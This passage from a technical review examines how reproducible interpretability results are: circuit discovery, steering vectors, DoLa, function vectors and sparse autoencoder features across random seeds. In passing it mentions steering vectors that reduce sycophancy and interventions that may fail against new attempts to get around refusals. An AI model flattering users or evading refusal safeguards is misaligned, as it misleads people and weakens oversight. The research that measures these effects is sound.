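Changing the search settings could have a larger effect than changing the data. For the date task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, seven versions of the search were compared with the median circuit, which had 28 edges. Replacing activations with those from a corrupted prompt, instead of with average activations, gave a circuit of 16 edges and an index of 0.57. When the scores were also combined by their median instead of their sum, the circuit had 10 edges and an index of 0.09.

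The index depends partly on the circuits' sizes. An index of 0.57 equals 16/28, so the larger circuit must have contained all 16 edges of the smaller one. The circuit with 10 edges shared only 3 with the median circuit, but even sharing all 10 would have given an index of 0.36.

These three circuits each disagreed with the full model on 19% to 20% of prompts, so very different lists of edges can reproduce a behaviour about equally well. But on the other two tasks, every version of the search gave circuits that disagreed with this model on at least 69% of prompts, and the instability of such poor circuits is weak evidence about whether good ones are unstable.

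The study covers one family of search methods and three simple tasks with clear rules. The Jaccard index also counts every edge equally, so it could miss a stable core of important edges when minor ones vary. Méloux and colleagues point out that some of the instability may be noise that more data or better approximations could reduce.

### Circuits under different defensible analyses

Two competent researchers can also study the same model with the same software and choose different settings. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) preregistered a test of how often they would reach different conclusions about GPT-2 on the Mary and John task. The settings included the search method, the way of removing an edge, the corrupted prompts and the metric for judging a circuit, and every option came from published software.

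Mahale tried 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers it mainly used and how many components it had. Mahale modelled these statements on the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

Two combinations drawn at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, at 41.1%, attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers. The next, at 28.5%, attributed it to a few components, mainly in late layers. The median Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was only 0.04.

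Much of this disagreement comes from differences in size, since the circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges. Nearly a quarter of all pairs compare a 10-edge circuit with one of at least 5,000 edges, and the index for such a pair cannot exceed 0.002. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and removed size from the statement, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. The disagreement for random circuits of matching sizes was 38.2%, so the search finds some real structure.

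However, the 27.1% figure includes circuits with 5,000 or more edges, which involve so much of the network that they all produced the same statement. Among circuits of 10 to 2,000 edges, pairs of the same size disagreed on the fuller statement 34% to 58% of the time, depending on size.

Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on only 60% of prompts, barely more than their individual accuracies would produce by chance. This counts against the idea that different edges carry out the same computation, although the smallest circuits were right only about half the time and may not have been performing the task at all.

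Standardising the metric reduced the disagreement from 73.2% to 59.4%. Fixing the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, reduced it only to 73.1%. A researcher who repeated one analysis with many seeds would therefore have missed almost all of this variation.

The study's 95% interval for the main figure, 72.5% to 73.8%, describes uncertainty only within this set of combinations, not across other models or tasks. Of the circuits, 52% came from one of the four metrics. Mahale has preregistered a repeat on another small model, Pythia-160M, but had not run it when the paper appeared.

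### Steering effects that differ between prompts

The effects of steering varied widely in early research. Tan and colleagues reported in 2024, according to Braun, that steering vectors improve the average result for many behaviours but have little or the opposite effect on some inputs. They found that reliability depended heavily on the behaviour and that some behaviours could not be steered at all.

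An intervention can have a positive average effect and still make the answers worse on many prompts. In the earlier invented example, the true effect of a vector varied across prompts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the average effect is 10 points and the effects follow a bell curve, the vector makes the answers worse on about 31% of prompts. The 95% interval for the average could still be far above zero.

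*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* reports that, on a dataset about support for gun rights, stronger steering moved the average smoothly in the intended direction but moved a significant fraction of individual examples the opposite way. The same post describes an autoencoder feature that seemed important for the Mary and John task as a whole but was involved only when the names appeared in one of their two possible orders.

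The post recommends reporting an effect's variance along with its average. It also warns against removing examples from a dataset until the variance falls, because a researcher who does this can easily end up selecting the data that support her claim.

When answers are sampled, counting the prompts that got worse overstates how many prompts steering harms. Suppose a vector raises the chance of a good answer from 45% to 55% on every prompt, and the researcher generates ten answers per prompt in each condition. About a quarter of the prompts will still have fewer good answers with steering, by chance. To estimate how many prompts steering harms, she has to subtract the generation noise, as in the earlier calculation of *w*. Braun avoids this problem by reading the model's scores for the two answer tokens directly.

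Braun also looked for signs that predict which behaviours a vector will steer reliably. One is how well the training pairs agree on a direction, measured by the average cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the final vector. Another is how far apart the activations for the two kinds of answer lie along the vector:

separation = distance between the two averages / √(average of the two variances)

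Braun tested each vector on 500 prompts outside its training data. Across the 36 behaviours, higher values of both measures went with larger effects and fewer prompts on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. A researcher can calculate both measures from the training activations before generating any steered answers, so they could help her decide which behaviours to screen.

Braun proposes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. The correlations are consistent with this, but they come from one layer of one model and from questions with two possible answers. They may not hold for long, freely written answers.

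### Steering methods tried on more models

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three steering methods whose original studies had used only a few models. One of them, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. It compares the final layer's prediction for each token with an earlier layer's and favours tokens whose probability rises from the earlier layer to the final one.

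DoLa's reported gain on one measure from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by about half when Da Silva and colleagues recalculated it. The measure is the share of probability that a model gives to true answers. The original study reported that DoLa raised this share from 0.41 to 0.64 for the 7-billion-parameter version of the first Llama model. The calculation had skipped the step that converts DoLa's adjusted scores into probabilities, and skipping it can favour an answer because of its length. With that step included, the share rose only to 0.52.

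The cause was a calculation error, not luck or selection, and it did not affect every result. The gain in choosing the single best answer stayed at 6 percentage points, and the gain on a second test of factual accuracy rose from 4 points to 5.

The original DoLa study covered only the first Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on nine other models using TruthfulQA and reported its most favourable settings for each. One model became better at choosing the best answer, five stayed the same and three became worse. Selecting the settings this way should have made the results look better.

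The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. A researcher gives the model several examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, extracts a vector from its activations, and then inserts that vector while the model answers a question without examples. Da Silva and colleagues tried this on 11 tasks and up to 36 models from 14 families, and compared the results with each model's accuracy when it was given five examples.

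| Method | Combinations of model and task that reached 50% of five-example accuracy | Reached 90% | Reached 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

The figures for the best settings are probably too high. The full search tried up to 64 combinations of strength and number of attention heads at each layer, compared with two by default, and kept the best score on 50 word pairs. With so few pairs, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the winner's curse could account for part of the improvement. The main conclusion still holds, because function vectors fell short of 90% in almost half of the combinations even after the full search.

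Models also differed in how they responded to the methods. Function vectors are based on the idea that a few attention heads carry the information about a task. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the vector for capital cities had little effect until it included 128 heads, about 10% of the total. Da Silva and colleagues looked for a difference in design or training that would explain why only some models respond, but could not establish one.

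These experiments show that an effect found in a few models was poor evidence about models in general, but not that the original effects were false. The unit of analysis for such a general claim is the model, or arguably the model family, and the original studies included very few of either.

### Autoencoder features that change with the seed

The natural way to repeat a sparse autoencoder result is to train a new autoencoder from a different seed. Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds in one large autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues compared individual features across 96 smaller ones, counting two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. About 52% of the features in a typical run had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% had a match in at most 5%.

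These shares depend on the design of the autoencoder. When it could use 80 features per token instead of 32, the unstable share rose from 5% to 12%. An older design that penalises large coefficients had fewer than 1% unstable features but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8%. All the runs used the same data in the same order, so the figures reflect only the effect of different starting weights.

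Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable features are not just noise. Autoencoders may find the same subspace, or group of directions, in each run but divide it into different features, much as two surveyors can describe the same flat field with different pairs of axes.

To test this, they took the main directions spanned by the unstable features in one run and found that these accurately described the unstable features in other runs, although the individual features seldom matched. They also built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders trained on these data recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but each feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

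The artificial data show that a shared subspace can produce unstable features, but not that it explains every unstable feature in a real model. If the explanation is right, researchers may get more repeatable results by editing a whole subspace instead of one feature. They would need to test this on the model's behaviour, because directions that match can still differ in their effects.

When autoencoders were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, a control similar to the dead-salmon test, most of the stable features disappeared. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, so a convincing description is not evidence that a feature will recur.

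Researchers usually study the features with the largest effects, but these can be the least stable. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

They traced this to a few extremely large activations, which make one direction account for most of the variation in a layer. Each autoencoder can rebuild that direction from a different set of features, whose other components cancel out. Removing one of these features disturbs the cancellation and makes the model's predictions worse. The measured effect is real for that autoencoder, but the feature is specific to one training run.

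Delisle and Tan corrected the problem by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For existing autoencoders, leaving features aligned with that direction out of the ranking worked about as well.

The correction also helped in an intervention test, in which the researchers edited five of the top features to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". With the original ranking, none of the edits worked in GPT-2 or Pythia-1.4B. After they excluded the aligned features, 9% worked in GPT-2 and 32% in Pythia-1.4B.

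The problem did not appear in every model. In two Gemma models, 87% and 92% of the top 50 features already had a match. The average for whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68% after the correction, so the correction does not solve seed dependence in general.

These findings seem to contradict Gerasimov and colleagues' result that unstable features matter less, but that study masked random groups of unstable features, while Delisle and Tan examined the top 50 out of about 3,000. Across all features, they also found a weak tendency for important ones to recur more often. A typical unstable feature may therefore matter little, even though a researcher who picks the feature with the largest effect often gets one that is specific to her autoencoder.

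Matching directions only indirectly tests whether an intervention is repeatable. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested the effects directly in image-processing networks. Li removed a feature from one autoencoder and its closest match from another, then compared the changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the autoencoder. None passed when Li shuffled the matches. The same test would be useful for language models, where the pass rate could be quite different.

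### Claims that the evidence does not test

Some claims go beyond what an experiment measured, however precise the measurement was. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that this is common in interpretability. They distinguish evidence that two things occur together from evidence that changing one changes the other on average, and both from claims about what would have happened on a particular prompt.

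| Method | What the evidence supports | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | These features reconstruct the activations well | These are the model's unique set of concepts |
| Automatic description of a feature | The description predicts when the feature is active | The feature represents that concept |
| Circuit discovery | Removing the circuit changes behaviour on the tested prompts | This circuit is the key mechanism behind the behaviour |

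If changing a layer's activations changes how often a model refuses harmful requests, those activations affect refusals on the prompts tested. The researcher still can't conclude that this is the only mechanism, or that the intervention will work against new attempts to get around refusals.

More data would not close these gaps, as the previous section explained. The researcher has to run a different experiment or make a narrower claim. For instance, she could test whether a circuit is the key mechanism by searching for other circuits that work equally well.

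Claims about a single case may be easier to test in a network than in medicine, because a researcher can rerun the network on the same prompt with one activation changed. It is harder to know which concept that edit changes. Joshi and colleagues give the example of data in which the sentiment and topic of a text always change together. An autoencoder trained on such data cannot separate the two, so an edit meant to change the sentiment may also change the topic.

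Some researchers reply that interpretability should be judged by its practical results, whether or not it finds the true mechanism. A steering vector that reliably reduces sycophancy is useful even if nobody knows why it works. Joshi and colleagues agree that practical tests are valuable but argue that researchers still need a reason to expect that success on one set of prompts will carry over to another.

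The table shows how overclaiming can happen, but not how many published papers overclaim. Measuring that would require choosing a sample of papers by a stated rule and having several readers independently compare each claim with its evidence. Words such as "controls" and "mediates" are open to interpretation, so the readers might often disagree. With a small sample and weak agreement, the estimated rate would be very uncertain.

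### The missing evidence on inflation

None of these studies measures how much published intervention effects are inflated on average. To do that, researchers would have to repeat a representative set of published experiments on fresh prompts, using the same model and intervention as each original. The large replication projects in the social sciences did something similar. The DoLa effect clearly shrank when its score was recalculated, but that is a single case with an unusual cause.

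Results can be unstable without being inflated. If different settings give effects of 5, 10 and 15 points and researchers choose among them without looking at the results, the published effects will be correct on average. If they report only the largest, the published effect will be 15 points. Mahale's results suggest that researchers have plenty of freedom in choosing an analysis, but not that they choose the most favourable one.

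The overstatement Hu and Tang measured in self-improvement loops is probably the closest evidence of how large the problem is. Researchers who steer activations may select less aggressively than those loops did, or they may try more configurations than they report.

It would be feasible to test directly whether published effects are inflated. Suppose that the inflation averages 3 percentage points, and that the gap between an original effect and its repeat has a standard deviation of 8 points. A project would need to repeat about 56 published effects to have 80% power to detect the inflation, according to the earlier formula for sample size. Many of the models are freely available, so most of the work would be reconstructing each original intervention accurately.
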